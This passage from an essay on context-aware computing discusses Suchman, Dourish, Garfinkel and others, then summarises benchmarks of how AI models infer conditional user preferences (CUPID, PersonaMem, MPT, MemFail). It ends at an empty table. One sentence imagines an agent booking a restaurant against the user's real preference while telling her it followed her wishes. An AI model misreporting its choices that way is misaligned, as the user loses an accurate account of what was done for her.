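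Suchman contrasts two navigators to explain what the theory leaves out. The European navigator charts a course and keeps to it throughout the voyage. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman holds that all action resembles his, even when it follows a plan, because a plan never covers everything a person encounters while carrying it out.

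Suchman still considers plans useful, and compares them to maps. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to look at it, and a plan can be brief for the same reason. Dourish's earlier essay *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing* also stresses that Suchman keeps plans as one of several resources people use to decide what to do next.

Some supporters of the planning theory tried to fill the gaps by listing background knowledge. In 1977 Schank and Abelson proposed that people know each familiar situation, such as a restaurant meal or a birthday party, as a script, which is a standard sequence of actions. Suchman objected that every such list is partial, and that researchers had found no way to decide what to put on it without relying on further unstated judgements. Dinner with Ortiz could also start as a business meal and turn into a birthday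 party. Schank and Abelson called it a "distraction" when one script interrupts another, and Suchman notes that they said little about it.

Rules for inferring what someone means have a similar weakness. In an example that Suchman takes from the linguist John Gumperz, a secretary asks a colleague whether she will be there for the next ten minutes, and the colleague tells the secretary to take her break. An analyst could write a rule that such a question, asked around break time, is a request for cover. Gumperz thought such rules were too narrow to cover many situations and too loose to predict people's replies.

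### Garfinkel on rules and unstated knowledge

Suchman and Dourish both rely on ethnomethodology, an approach to sociology that Harold Garfinkel developed. Ethnomethodologists study the everyday methods by which people make their actions understandable to one another. Garfinkel held that a rule is real only to the extent that people adopt it, point to it and show each other that they are following it. Sociologists had often explained orderly behaviour by norms that people absorb from their society and then obey, and Garfinkel called the imaginary person who behaves this way a "cultural dope".

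One of Garfinkel's classroom exercises bears on whether anyone can write a condition down in full. As Suchman describes it, he asked students to report a short conversation in two columns, with the words spoken on the left and what the speakers had understood on the right. When he pressed them to be more exact, the right-hand column kept growing. Finally he told them to write for a reader who would know only what was on the page, taken literally, and they gave up. Suchman's explanation is that everything the students wrote to clarify the conversation added something new that needed explaining, so they were not just copying out a list of shared assumptions already in their heads.

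The same thing can happen to "when I host clients". If asked what she means, the restaurant user might say that a client is anyone whose company pays hers. She might then exclude clients who are also friends, make an exception for friends whose contracts are up for renewal, and have to decide how close to the renewal date the exception begins. She probably had no view about most of this when she first mentioned quiet restaurants, so she would be extending the condition as she explained it.

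However, the exercise proves less than it may seem to, because Garfinkel set the unusual standard that a description must satisfy a reader who knows nothing else. An assistant only needs a description good enough to choose a restaurant, and "clients, unless they're really friends" might work for years.

### Sacks on being ordinary

Harvey Sacks founded conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk. In an essay on "being ordinary", he examined how people treat most of what they mention as unremarkable. Dourish gives the example of someone who says, "I saw an accident on my way to the bank this morning." The listener takes the accident to be the news and doesn't ask why the speaker was going to a bank, or how someone on the way there could see an accident. By mentioning the bank only in passing, the speaker presents it as ordinary, and the listener accepts this by not asking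 about it.

Dourish concludes that people make things ordinary by how they talk and act, that speaker and listener have to do this together, and that what counts as ordinary depends on the group. Astronauts can mention in passing that Africa is going by below them, while anyone else who did so would have to explain. He claims that context works the same way, with the people involved separating what they are doing from its background and continually adjusting that division.

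### From relevance to context

A conversation about a book shows how Dourish gets from talk to software. The book's author is central to it, and the player who scored the winning goal in the 1953 English cup final is irrelevant. In between are matters that have some bearing on the talk, such as the author's coming visit to a local bookshop or the friends' earlier conversations. Dourish thinks that people usually mean these matters of middling relevance when they speak of context. His argument then runs as follows:

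1. The context of a conversation consists of the matters that have a middling relevance to it.
2. The speakers can change how relevant a matter is at any point. They may change the subject, discover that an assumption was false, or decide that the place is too public and move.
3. So nobody can determine before the conversation which matters will be its context.
4. So a designer cannot encode the context beforehand, and since the talk itself determines what is relevant, context is not separate from the activity.

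The third step is sound if "determine" means "guarantee", but people may still be able to predict what will be relevant. The result of a chess game also emerges from the players' moves, yet a spectator who knows their ratings can often guess the winner. Similarly, most conversations about a book probably stay close to the book.

The argument also concerns the relevance of facts, not the facts themselves. Software can record a conversation's location at the start, but it can't determine for certain whether the location will become relevant. The conclusion covers only what designers encode beforehand, so it gives no reason to think that software couldn't revise its representation of the situation as people talk.

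Dourish takes another reason to distrust fixed lists from Etienne Wenger's work on how people learn a trade. A new apprentice in a shoemaker's workshop can tell pieces of leather apart only by features such as size, shape and colour. With experience he sees how durable and workable each piece is and what he could make from it, so more of the workshop becomes relevant to what he does. Similarly, the restaurant user may find after a dozen client dinners that she cares about round tables, which neither she nor a designer would have listed at the start.

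### Dinner with a client who has become a friend

Suppose that Ortiz has been the user's client for six years and her friend for three, and the user's contact list correctly lists Ortiz as both. The two arrange dinner without saying what it is for. They talk about their children, and then Ortiz asks whether the user has looked at the new contract. They are having dinner as friends if the user answers, "Let's leave that until Monday," and Ortiz laughs and drops it, but it becomes a business dinner if the user takes out her notes.

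Here the records are complete, but even the user could not say on Monday what kind of dinner Thursday's would be. This differs from the entry for Ortiz that had only a phone number, where the missing fact existed and somebody could have filled it in. *Operationalizing context in context-aware artifacts* (2002) draws the practical lesson that a device may determine a different context from the one the people have negotiated.

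The assistant still has to book a table before Thursday, and it can estimate probabilities even when a fact is undecided. It can read the 30 percent in the earlier calculation, which favoured the quiet restaurant, as the chance that the two will end up treating the dinner as business.

But the calculation assumed that the choice of restaurant would not affect the chance of a business dinner. People are more likely to discuss contracts in a quiet room with well-spaced tables than in a crowded tapas bar. Suppose the chance of a business dinner is 40 percent in the quiet restaurant and 10 percent in the noisy one. With the same costs as before, $20 for a dull evening with a friend and $100 for a client in a noisy place, the quiet restaurant has an expected cost of $12 (0.6 × $20) and the noisy one $10 (0.1 × $100), so the assistant should book the noisy one. Context and activity are inseparable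 here because the booking helps create the condition on which it depends. A model can represent this effect only if its designer has thought to include it.

The two diners may also disagree. Dourish holds that something becomes context only when the people involved mutually recognise it, so it is unclear what the context is if Ortiz leaves thinking that they discussed business and the user thinks that they avoided it. Suchman quotes Gumperz's observation that people often leave a conversation satisfied and find out later that they disagree about what was said.

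People can believe they share an understanding when they don't. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students asked a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students found sensible advice in the replies. When one answer contradicted another, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper purpose, or they reinterpreted what he had said before. So an account of context as a joint achievement needs a way to tell real agreement from apparent agreement.

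### A strong and a weak reading

Dourish's paper supports a strong conclusion and a weaker one. The strong conclusion is that context is not the kind of thing anyone can model, so a better model would not help. Dourish calls the engineers' mistake a "category error" and suggests that it may never be possible to extract meaning from the social world and encode it. The weaker conclusion is that no list of features that designers fix in advance will be enough for every occasion.

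His wording allows both. He says that context is not the kind of thing that engineers can model "using the four principles above", which does not rule out a model that drops some of those principles, such as one that selects the relevant features afresh on each occasion.

The strong reading depends on two premises. One is that an activity's context consists entirely of what the participants recognise and treat as relevant. This is plausible for whether a dinner counts as business, but not for everything that bears on the choice of restaurant. If Ortiz has a nut allergy that neither of them thinks to mention, some restaurants are still a bad choice. A defender of Dourish could reply that the allergy becomes context only once somebody takes account of it. But an assistant has to choose a suitable restaurant, and the allergy affects which ones are suitable whether or not it counts as context.

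The other premise is that software cannot represent what people create by treating it as real. Ordinary records suggest that it can. Debts and engagements exist because people agree that they do, and we record both successfully. A record of an engagement is not the agreement, and it goes out of date if the couple separate, but until then others can learn what they need to know from it. To defend the premise, one would have to show that the context of everyday activities changes too quickly, or has too many details, for any record of it to be useful. Garfinkel's exercise shows only that a description cannot be complete, and an incomplete description can still be useful.

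The weak reading requires only that different features matter on different occasions and that nobody can list them all beforehand. Both claims are compatible with positivist social science, and examples like the crutches and the shoemaker's leather are good evidence for them. But these examples do not show how often a fixed list fails, and Dourish, whose aim was conceptual, did not measure it. A short list may almost always be enough for choosing the nearest printer.

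Saul Greenberg, one of the researchers whom the journal *Human-Computer Interaction* invited to respond to the Context Toolkit in 2001, reached a similar position from a concern with design. Moran and Dourish (2001), in *Introduction to This Special Issue on Context-Aware Computing*, describe his essay as an attempt to connect practical design with theories of situated action. Greenberg called context "a dynamic construct" (quoted by Salvador and Anderson) and wanted designers to view it over a period of time and across episodes of use. He was objecting to a fixed description of context, and a designer could at least partly meet that objection by revising the description after each dinner. Even a description that was always up to date would not answer Dourish's claim, which is about what context is.

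### What people bring from earlier occasions

People can book and prepare for a dinner only because some of its context is already settled. In *A New Role for Anthropology?* (2006), Räsänen and Nyce criticise Suchman's and Lave's accounts for reducing the social world to a series of separate acts, as if people made it up as they went along, and for neglecting the structure, history and culture that give those acts meaning. They credit Dourish with a broader idea of context than Suchman's but find his account too reductive as well.

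*A Historical View of Context* (Chalmers, 2004) develops this point into an alternative. It draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who faulted ethnomethodologists for concentrating on the people present and underestimating the influence of everyone else. For Giddens, social structures such as grammar or a company's hierarchy exist only in what people do and remember, but they also constrain what people do next. Chalmers concludes that the past is part of the present context. The user and Ortiz are free to decide what kind of occasion Thursday's dinner is, but they have six years of meals together behind them, and if they talked business at nearly all of those, they may do so on Thursday too.

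Dourish's own examples rely on such regularities. The remark about the accident works only because speaker and listener already know that people run errands in the morning and pass through streets where cars collide. They apply this knowledge in the conversation but don't create it there. The interruptibility studies show that software can use such regularities too. If talking and telephone use had meant something new each time, no model could have used them to predict an administrator's ratings.

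Chalmers and his colleagues at Glasgow built George Square, a system that made recommendations from records of past activity without sorting that activity into kinds of situation. It ran on tablet computers carried by pairs of tourists and logged where they went, what they photographed and which web pages they read. To make a recommendation, it searched the logs for earlier periods that shared places and pages with the current visit, then suggested other places, photographs and pages from those periods. Designers decided what the system would log, but they didn't have to define "sightseeing" or "shopping". User trials were still in progress when Chalmers described the system, so it is evidence that such a design is possible, but not that its recommendations were good.

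### Partial descriptions and Dourish's own systems

Chalmers also argues that designers cannot leave context to the users. Every program stores some things and omits others, so its designer influences what people can do with it. In his view, designers always reduce and formalise context, and can choose only how. For example, a calendar with one line per appointment makes some descriptions of a dinner easier to record than others.

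Suchman's comparison with maps implies that a partial description can still be useful if the person reading it can look at the situation. "Ortiz: client, friend" narrows down what Thursday's dinner might be without settling it, and would prompt a human assistant to wonder what kind of dinner it is. Problems arise when software treats the description as the whole situation and acts on it without looking further.

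Dourish himself proposed three kinds of system, which would make little sense if nothing about a situation could usefully be represented:

- Systems that display their own state. His example shows people how secure their network connection is at present, so that they can judge whether it is secure enough for the task at hand.
- Systems that people can adapt at a deep level. Emigré, a project of his group, let applications move between devices and reorganise themselves to suit each one, with their internal structure open to some inspection and change by the user.
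- Systems in which people arrange information as they work. Users lay out items on a screen like cards on a table, and the software looks for piles, columns and clusters.

The first two designs represent the state of machines and leave people to decide what that state means, so they are consistent with even the strong reading. The card-table design goes further, because the software interprets an arrangement that people have made. When it treats five cards as a pile, it models a small part of what the users are doing. It takes the structure from their activity rather than from a list of categories, so it is a good example of the weak reading in practice. But Chalmers points out that the software can detect a cluster without any information about what it is a cluster of.

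Oulasvirta, Tamminen and Höök (2005), in *Comparing two approaches to context*, describe a realist camp, which believes that computers can recognise contexts that exist independently, and a constructivist camp, which believes that people create contexts and that computers should give them resources for managing them. They find deep disagreements between the two in three areas of application, but conclude that each camp gains from considering the other's approach and that a middle ground exists. The restaurant booking seems to need both approaches, because the noise level of the room exists independently of the diners, while the purpose of the dinner depends on them.

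### Who acts on the description and who controls it

Two other critics focused more on what happens once a computer has a description of context than on what context is. In *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*, the interaction designer Erickson (2002) objects that calling computers "aware" overstates what they can do. A phone might detect that it is motionless in a dark, noisy place, but this is very different from knowing that its user is at the theatre. The word also obscures the technology's purpose, which is to let machines act without asking. In one of Erickson's examples, a driver leaves his rented car running while he gets out to buy a newspaper, and the car locks him out because it detects a closed door and a running engine.

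The manufacturer can add a rule that the doors lock only when someone presses the accelerator or there is a weight in the driver's seat, but Erickson imagines the doors locking again with a dog or a toddler in the car. Each new rule makes the system harder for users to understand, and it may still fail. Erickson's objection resembles the weak reading, but the explanation is different. Whether the driver is standing outside is a definite fact that does not depend on his interaction with the car, but the car lacks the sensors and common sense to work out that it should not lock the doors. The objection therefore depends on how capable machines are, whereas the strong reading of Dourish would apply to a machine of any ability.

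Erickson would let computers collect the cues and leave the interpretation to people. A caller would hear that Lee has been motionless in a dim, noisy place for 45 minutes, and would decide whether to let the phone ring. Erickson expects callers to judge this much better than a computer would. The interruptibility research gives some reason for doubt, because observers who watched video of strangers at work did no better than a model using simple sensor data. Lee's colleagues would know more about Lee than those observers knew about the strangers, but they would have much less information than a video provides.

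Jonathan Grudin, another contributor to the 2001 issue, worried about what is lost when a computer stores information. As Moran and Dourish summarise his essay, a record is always less rich than the activity it describes, and people who normally control how others interpret information about them can lose that control once it is on a disk. Suppose the assistant files Thursday's dinner as "client dinner, Ortiz" because they did discuss the contract. A week later the accounts department finds the entry and asks why she didn't report the meal as a business gift. At the table, she and Ortiz could have changed the subject or made a joke of it. Grudin's worry would apply even if the label was correct when the assistant wrote it, because the people who gave the evening its meaning are not there when someone else reads the record.

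## Learning which condition a preference depends on

To act on a conditional preference, an assistant has to learn the condition. If the restaurant user had never mentioned clients and the assistant had only a list of her past bookings, it could see which dinners were in quiet restaurants, but not why she chose those restaurants.

### Why past behaviour fits several conditions

Suppose all six quiet dinners on the list were with clients and on weekdays. She may choose quiet restaurants because of the clients, or because she is tired after work. Both explanations fit the list equally well, so if the assistant had no reason to favour one beforehand, "client" and "weekday" each keep a probability of 0.5. Another sixty weekday dinners with clients wouldn't change these probabilities. Statisticians call this a problem of identification.

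To separate the explanations, the assistant needs a dinner for which they make different predictions. Suppose she picks a quiet restaurant 90 percent of the time when her condition holds and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't. She now books a quiet restaurant for a client on a Saturday. That booking has a probability of 0.9 if clients are the condition and 0.3 if weekdays are. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability it gave to the new evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

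P(client | quiet Saturday dinner with a client) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A second dinner of this kind would raise the probability of "client" to 0.9. A lively weekday dinner with a friend would have been more informative than the first Saturday dinner. Its probability is 0.7 if the preference depends on clients and 0.1 if it depends on weekdays, so on its own it would raise the probability of "client" from 0.5 to 0.875. An assistant that takes notes only when the user chooses something quiet would miss that evidence.

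The assistant doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. With "client" at 0.75, the chance that she wants a quiet restaurant depends on the dinner as follows:

| Next dinner | If clients are the condition | If weekdays are the condition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, weekday | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Client, Saturday | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Friend, weekday | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Friend, Saturday | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

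A wrong explanation for the preference does no harm at a weekday dinner with a client or a Saturday dinner with a friend. It matters at a Saturday dinner with a client or a weekday dinner with a friend, and the assistant is still unsure about the latter.

Real cases have many more than two candidates. If ten features were true of every quiet dinner, the condition could be any one or any combination of them, which makes 1,023 possibilities. The user may also like quiet at every dinner. If "client", "weekday" and "always" start with equal probabilities, the quiet Saturday dinner lowers "weekday" to 0.14 and leaves the other two tied at 0.43. They stay tied until she has dinner with someone who isn't a client. If the real condition isn't among the candidates, the calculation will divide the probability among wrong answers.

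### What a language model adds

Most people would consider some conditions more likely than others before seeing any evidence. They know that people choose quiet places to talk business, so "client" should start with a higher probability than "months with an R in them". Language models have learned a lot of this common knowledge, and they can also suggest conditions that no designer listed.

*Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes a way to use this knowledge without leaving the whole inference to the model. The method prompts a language model once to estimate how a user would trade off the features of a choice, such as how much she would pay for one of them. A statistical model starts from this estimate and updates it with the user's actual choices. Asking the language model to predict choices directly from past ones was never significantly better than this method and was up to 18 percentage points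 less accurate. On most of the datasets, a starting estimate based only on a description of the task worked almost as well as one that also used information about the user, so the language model contributed mainly knowledge about the kind of choice and little about the particular person.

That knowledge makes the assistant slower to learn what an unusual user wants. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 for "client" and 0.1 for "weekday", but this user wants quiet because she is tired after work. After one quiet weekday dinner with a friend, the probability of "client" falls only to 0.75. It falls to 0.5 after a second such dinner, and "weekday" becomes the more probable condition only after a third.

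An assistant that counts what a user does most often still has to work out why the user does it. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a test of agents that browse the web for a user, includes someone who repeatedly clicks both "Mystery" and "Ratings>6.0" on the same film site. The counts don't show which habit a new request refers to. Choosing the most frequent option worked more than three quarters of the time, but only after the researchers had supplied the type of preference the request involved.

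Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate the cost of inferring the wrong context from other mistakes. Let Δ be how much better the user finds one answer than another, and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. If *c* is the true context and *ĉ* the one the model infers, then

|Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>ĉ</sub>| ≤ |Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>c</sub>| + |Δ̂<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>ĉ</sub>|

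The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is how much the wrong context changes its estimate. It is zero when both contexts lead to the same estimate, as they do for a client on a weekday.

Pitis and colleagues also measured how quickly a model can learn about a user from the user's choices. They wrote five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would, and then had it infer the profile from some of those choices. A second model predicted the user's other choices. It was right 52.8 percent of the time with no profile, 63.7 percent with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2 percent with one inferred from 32, and 80.3 percent with the true profile. A few dozen choices can therefore reveal a good deal about a person, but each profile applied to every request, so the model never had to work out when a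 preference holds.

### CUPID: conditions that the request names

CUPID, the test with the researcher who writes differently for Dr. Chen and Dr. Park, does require an assistant to learn which condition a preference depends on. Kim and colleagues built 756 histories from 252 invented people. Each history has eight earlier sessions with an assistant, followed by a new request. A language model played the user and hinted at the preference by complaining about the assistant's drafts and correcting them until one satisfied the preference. Kim and colleagues chose a weak model as the assistant so that the user would have to give more feedback. Human annotators checked whether the hints were sufficient, and the researchers revised about 9 percent of the cases.

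One of the invented users is a chemistry teacher. His slides for regular classes should rely on visual demonstrations, while those for his advanced class should rely on written explanations, with small diagrams in the corners. Each invented person appears in three kinds of case:

- In a consistent case, two of the eight sessions involve the same circumstance as the new request, and the user wanted the same thing in both.
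- A contrastive case adds two sessions with a similar circumstance and the opposite preference, as with the teacher's two classes.
- In a changing case, the user first held the opposite preference in the same circumstance and later changed his mind.

The model has to state what the user will want this time. GPT-4o breaks both the true preference and the model's statement into short checklist items and compares them, giving half credit for partial matches. Precision is the share of the model's items that belong to the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference's items that the model included. Suppose the true preference for the advanced class has three items: written explanations first, small diagrams, and diagrams in the corners. A model that answers "written explanations, small diagrams, a formal tone and a closing quiz" has a precision of 50 percent (two of its four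 items) and a recall of 67 percent (two of three). F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only if both are high.

None of the ten models reached 50 percent precision or 65 percent recall on average across the three kinds of case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and it did slightly better on consistent cases alone, with 52.5 percent precision and 66.3 percent recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with only the relevant sessions | F1 with summaries |
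|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 71.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 45.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 30.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 41.8 |

In Kim and colleagues' oracle setting, the models saw only the sessions that shared the new request's preference. Most models scored roughly 20 to 30 points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in picking out the right sessions. The researchers also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86 percent described a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40 percent of its worst answers. In another 50 percent, it hardly used the history and relied on what the request itself suggested.

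The models seldom had trouble acting on a preference when it was given to them. Kim and colleagues also had them write the slides, code or letters that the user asked for, and scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 6.46 when it had to infer the preference and 9.20 when it was given the preference.

Eight of the ten models did best on the changing cases, which the researchers had expected to be the hardest. This is probably because the models gave most weight to recent sessions, and in a changing case the current preference tends to come last. A good score on these cases may therefore show only that the model copied the latest preference. Such a model would wrongly apply a user's preference from last night's dinner with a friend to tomorrow's dinner with a client.

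In the summary setting, each model condensed every session into a short text and then worked from those texts. This raised the weakest model's score by 13 points and slightly lowered the scores of the strongest. Most of the gains were in recall. The summaries made preferences easier to find but did not help the models choose the sessions that mattered.

CUPID is also easier than the Ortiz booking because every request names the circumstance that decides the preference. In an example from the *Dataset Card for CUPID Benchmark* (2025), the user asks for property listings "for first-time luxury buyers", and those buyers are the condition. The equivalent for the restaurant user would be "Book dinner with my client J. Ortiz". Only one circumstance matters in each session, so CUPID has no equivalent of weekday dinners that are all with clients. A model could therefore score highly on CUPID without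 being able to solve the identification problem. CUPID also does not isolate the question of whether to apply a known preference, which is the subject of Lu and colleagues' *PairPref*.

The scores are also old, since Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 that newer ones have replaced. The results are good evidence of where those models went wrong, but not of how often a current assistant would go wrong.

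### PersonaMem: preferences mentioned in passing

Users rarely correct an assistant as patiently as CUPID's simulated users do. More often they reveal a preference while asking for help with something else, such as polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 such users with more than 20,000 preferences between them. Each of its multiple-choice questions offers four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user. The researchers tested six OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

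On average, the models were right 42.1 percent of the time when the preference was the user's own, but only 17.5 percent of the time when they had to tell the user's preferences from other people's. Guessing among four answers would be right 25 percent of the time, so the models may have tended to choose the other person's preference rather than guessing at random. This is uncertain because the results varied widely, with a reported spread of 11.7 points either way, and the test also includes open-ended questions, to which the 25 percent baseline doesn't apply.

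An assistant could easily make this mistake with the restaurant user. If she pastes in a client's email complaining about noisy restaurants, the assistant may note that she likes quiet ones. It could also misjudge whose preference explains her past bookings. She may choose quiet restaurants for clients because the clients like them, in which case the assistant should suggest a crowded bar for a client who enjoys one.

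Accuracy also depended on whether a preference fit a stereotype of the user's background. It averaged 48.9 percent for preferences that did, 41.6 percent for neutral ones and 33.0 percent for those that went against the stereotype. The researchers sorted the preferences by showing each one to a model by itself and checking whether the model guessed a person like the real user. This is what one would expect if the models started from assumptions about groups and adjusted too little to the individual, as in the example of the tired user whose assistant was sure that clients were the reason.

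Longer histories did not explain the low scores in PersonaMem-v2, since removing about three quarters of the text made no significant difference. The models tested in CUPID, however, improved greatly when they saw only the relevant sessions. These results are compatible because the text removed from PersonaMem-v2 was programming and mathematics, which is easy to ignore. CUPID's irrelevant sessions contained the same user's preferences for other circumstances, which a model can easily mistake for the preference it needs.

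Jiang and colleagues improved Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, by rewarding it for answers that fitted the user. After training, it answered 53.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45.6 percent for GPT-5-Chat. A version that read the history in pieces and kept only a short running memory scored slightly higher, at 55.2 percent. Both versions were trained on 18,000 questions from the same dataset, though about different users, so some of the gain may come from learning the test's style.

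*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this test, evaluated newer models on records derived from real social-media activity, with more than a million events for 200 users. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 searching the records with tools, scored 53.7 percent overall, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 53.4 percent. These totals include tasks such as summarising messages, so they can't be compared with CUPID's. On questions about preferences that had changed or expired, the eight systems scored between 56.9 and 79.7 percent. Newer models can therefore often notice that a preference no longer holds, but this is a different skill from working out which situations a preference applies to.

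The recorded behaviour can also be ambiguous. In nearly 64 percent of the events, the user skipped a post, perhaps because she disliked it or perhaps because she was busy or distracted. When building the user profiles, the researchers therefore ignored isolated skips and required repeated evidence for everything else. A like or other explicit action counted as one point, and a weaker sign, such as watching to the end, counted as half a point. A lasting preference needed at least 20 points from explicit actions, and a short-term interest needed 3. These rules sensibly guard against accidents, but they can't separate conditions that always occur together. For example, sixty weekday dinners with clients would pass any such threshold without showing whether the clients or the weekdays mattered.

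### MPT: preferences that nobody stated

In PersonaMem-v2, the evidence for a preference is somewhere in the text. The MPT benchmark, from *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, also includes cases where the answer never appears in the text. Suppose a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, but has never booked a flight through the assistant. When she says, "Book a flight for my trip," the assistant has to infer from her choices with other tools that she likes to save money and would therefore want economy class.

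MPT has 4,695 cases built on 459 histories of about 15 sessions each. They cover five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy saving and travelling alone. In recall cases, the missing detail occurs several times in the history, so the model can copy it. In induction cases, it occurs only once, and the model needs evidence from other choices to tell whether it reflects a preference or chance. In transfer cases, such as the flight, the detail never occurs in the history.

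The researchers also designed a memory method called PREFINE, which stores a hypothesis about the user instead of a log. After each session, a language model proposes or revises the hypothesis. A verifier, also a language model, checks it against everything the user has done so far. If the hypothesis lacks support, or is too specific to be useful elsewhere, the verifier sends it back with comments, up to five times. The next table gives average F1 scores for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on requests that leave every detail open.

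| What the model works from | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Retrieved excerpts | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Notes kept by A-MEM, another memory system | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE's hypothesis | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Retrieval fails on the flight because there is no earlier text about flights to find. PREFINE nearly doubled the transfer score, though 32.3 is still low. Most of its advantage came from the verifier. In a comparison on three of the models, repeated revision without a verifier scored 13.4 on the open requests, worse than the 29.7 from reading the whole history. With the verifier, the score was 57.9. A language model can evidently write a plausible account of a user and keep revising it even as the account becomes less faithful to what the user did.

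MPT rewards a model for finding a general preference, however, and this limits what it can show about conditions. The researchers assume that each preference persists across a user's sessions and does not vary with the request. They treat choices that go the other way as interference, and measure it as

*I* = (4*C* + 0.25*U*) / (*R* + 4*C* + 0.25*U*)

where *R* is the number of choices that support the preference, *C* the number that conflict with it and *U* the number that have nothing to do with it. Suppose a user has made seven cheap bookings for herself and three expensive ones for clients. With no unrelated bookings, *I* is 12/19, or 0.63, and the correct answer to her next request is "cheap" because cheap bookings are in the majority. If the request is for another client, an assistant that has learned this lesson will book the wrong thing.

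The assumption is reasonable within MPT because the researchers created the conflicts by mixing in sessions from other simulated users with the opposite preference, so the contrary choices are noise. In a real person's history, contrary choices may be the best evidence of a condition, as the lively weekday dinner was. PREFINE could in principle store "cheap for herself, expensive for clients", since its hypothesis is ordinary text and can contain several constraints. But the researchers did not test whether a model would then choose the right constraint for each request.

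### Mistaking a condition for a trait

An assistant is especially likely to infer a general trait when it sees only one part of a user's life. If the user in the restaurant example uses the assistant only on her work computer, every dinner it books may be with a client. "She likes quiet restaurants" then fits the record as well as "She likes quiet restaurants for client dinners" does, and it is shorter and covers more requests. The assistant may therefore never learn the condition, so a stored note can lack it even if nothing was dropped in writing the note.

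Generalising is often useful, so forbidding it would be a poor solution. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants bullet points and a concise structure in work emails. An assistant can reasonably use a structured outline for her meeting summary too, because the same reason probably applies. It would go too far if it decided that she was impatient and answered her bluntly in casual chat. The paper's rule is that a broader preference must follow from the same underlying reason as the original, without new assumptions. This rule is sound, but it requires the assistant to know the reason, which past behaviour may not reveal.

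Some systems try to separate the two kinds of preference when they read the history. *EpiPersona* (2026) instructs a language model to list stable preferences, such as the user's values and personality, separately from dynamic ones that depend on the situation, such as tone and immediate purpose. Sorting by subject is only a rough guide, because a liking for quiet restaurants, for example, could belong in either list depending on the user. An assistant also can't sort preferences correctly if its memory supplies only fragments. In *HabitusMem*, Lu and colleagues point out that an instruction meant for one context then looks the same as a standing preference.

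A more cautious assistant would keep both explanations until evidence favors one, and would notice when they lead to different choices for the present request. Current models may not do this reliably. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences settle what to do from cases where they don't. An agent built on such a model could book a quiet restaurant for a friend and tell the user it was following her wishes.

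That booking could make the error harder to correct. If the user accepts it because changing it is too much trouble, her history will include a quiet dinner with a friend, which looks like evidence that she always likes quiet restaurants. It would have been evidence if she had chosen the restaurant herself, but the assistant chose it. The assistant therefore needs to record who made each choice and give little weight to the ones it made for her.

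## Whether stored memories keep the condition

An assistant may work out why a user wants a quiet restaurant, but by her next request it usually has only the note it saved. If that note leaves out the reason, the assistant loses the condition it had inferred.

### How a remark loses its condition

Suppose the user writes, "Somewhere quiet, please, since I'm hosting a client," and the assistant has instructions to save whatever will be useful later when the session ends. The preference for quiet seems lasting, but the client seems relevant only to that evening. An assistant that saves only lasting facts will therefore follow its instructions by recording "prefers quiet restaurants" and leaving out the client.

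Her wording makes the mistake easier. "Since" introduces a reason, and people often give reasons just to be polite. She didn't say "only when I host clients", so the assistant has to recognise that the reason also limits the preference.

The condition can also disappear after the first note. Some systems split a conversation into separate facts, such as "wanted a quiet restaurant" and "hosted a client on 12 March", without linking them. After a few more client dinners, the system may merge the restaurant notes because they repeat each other, but keep the client notes separate because they name different people. In much the same way, a system can turn an arrangement between two people into one person's preference.

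A memory can also keep too much detail. "Wanted quiet on 12 March with J. Ortiz" is accurate, but it covers only one evening and doesn't help with the next client. The assistant has to generalise from Ortiz to clients, but no further.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) tested four memory systems for this kind of loss: Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. It used generated short essays about people and pets who do something only under a certain condition, mixed with several facts that have no conditions. In the easy version, one sentence states the whole rule. The hard version spreads the rule over three sentences and avoids words such as "if" and "only", which is closer to how people talk. After a system stored an essay, GPT-5 mini used the retrieved memories to answer a question about a particular occasion.

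All four systems compressed the hard essays too much. The recorded failures show several ways to damage a condition:

| Rule in the essay | What the system retrieved |
|---|---|
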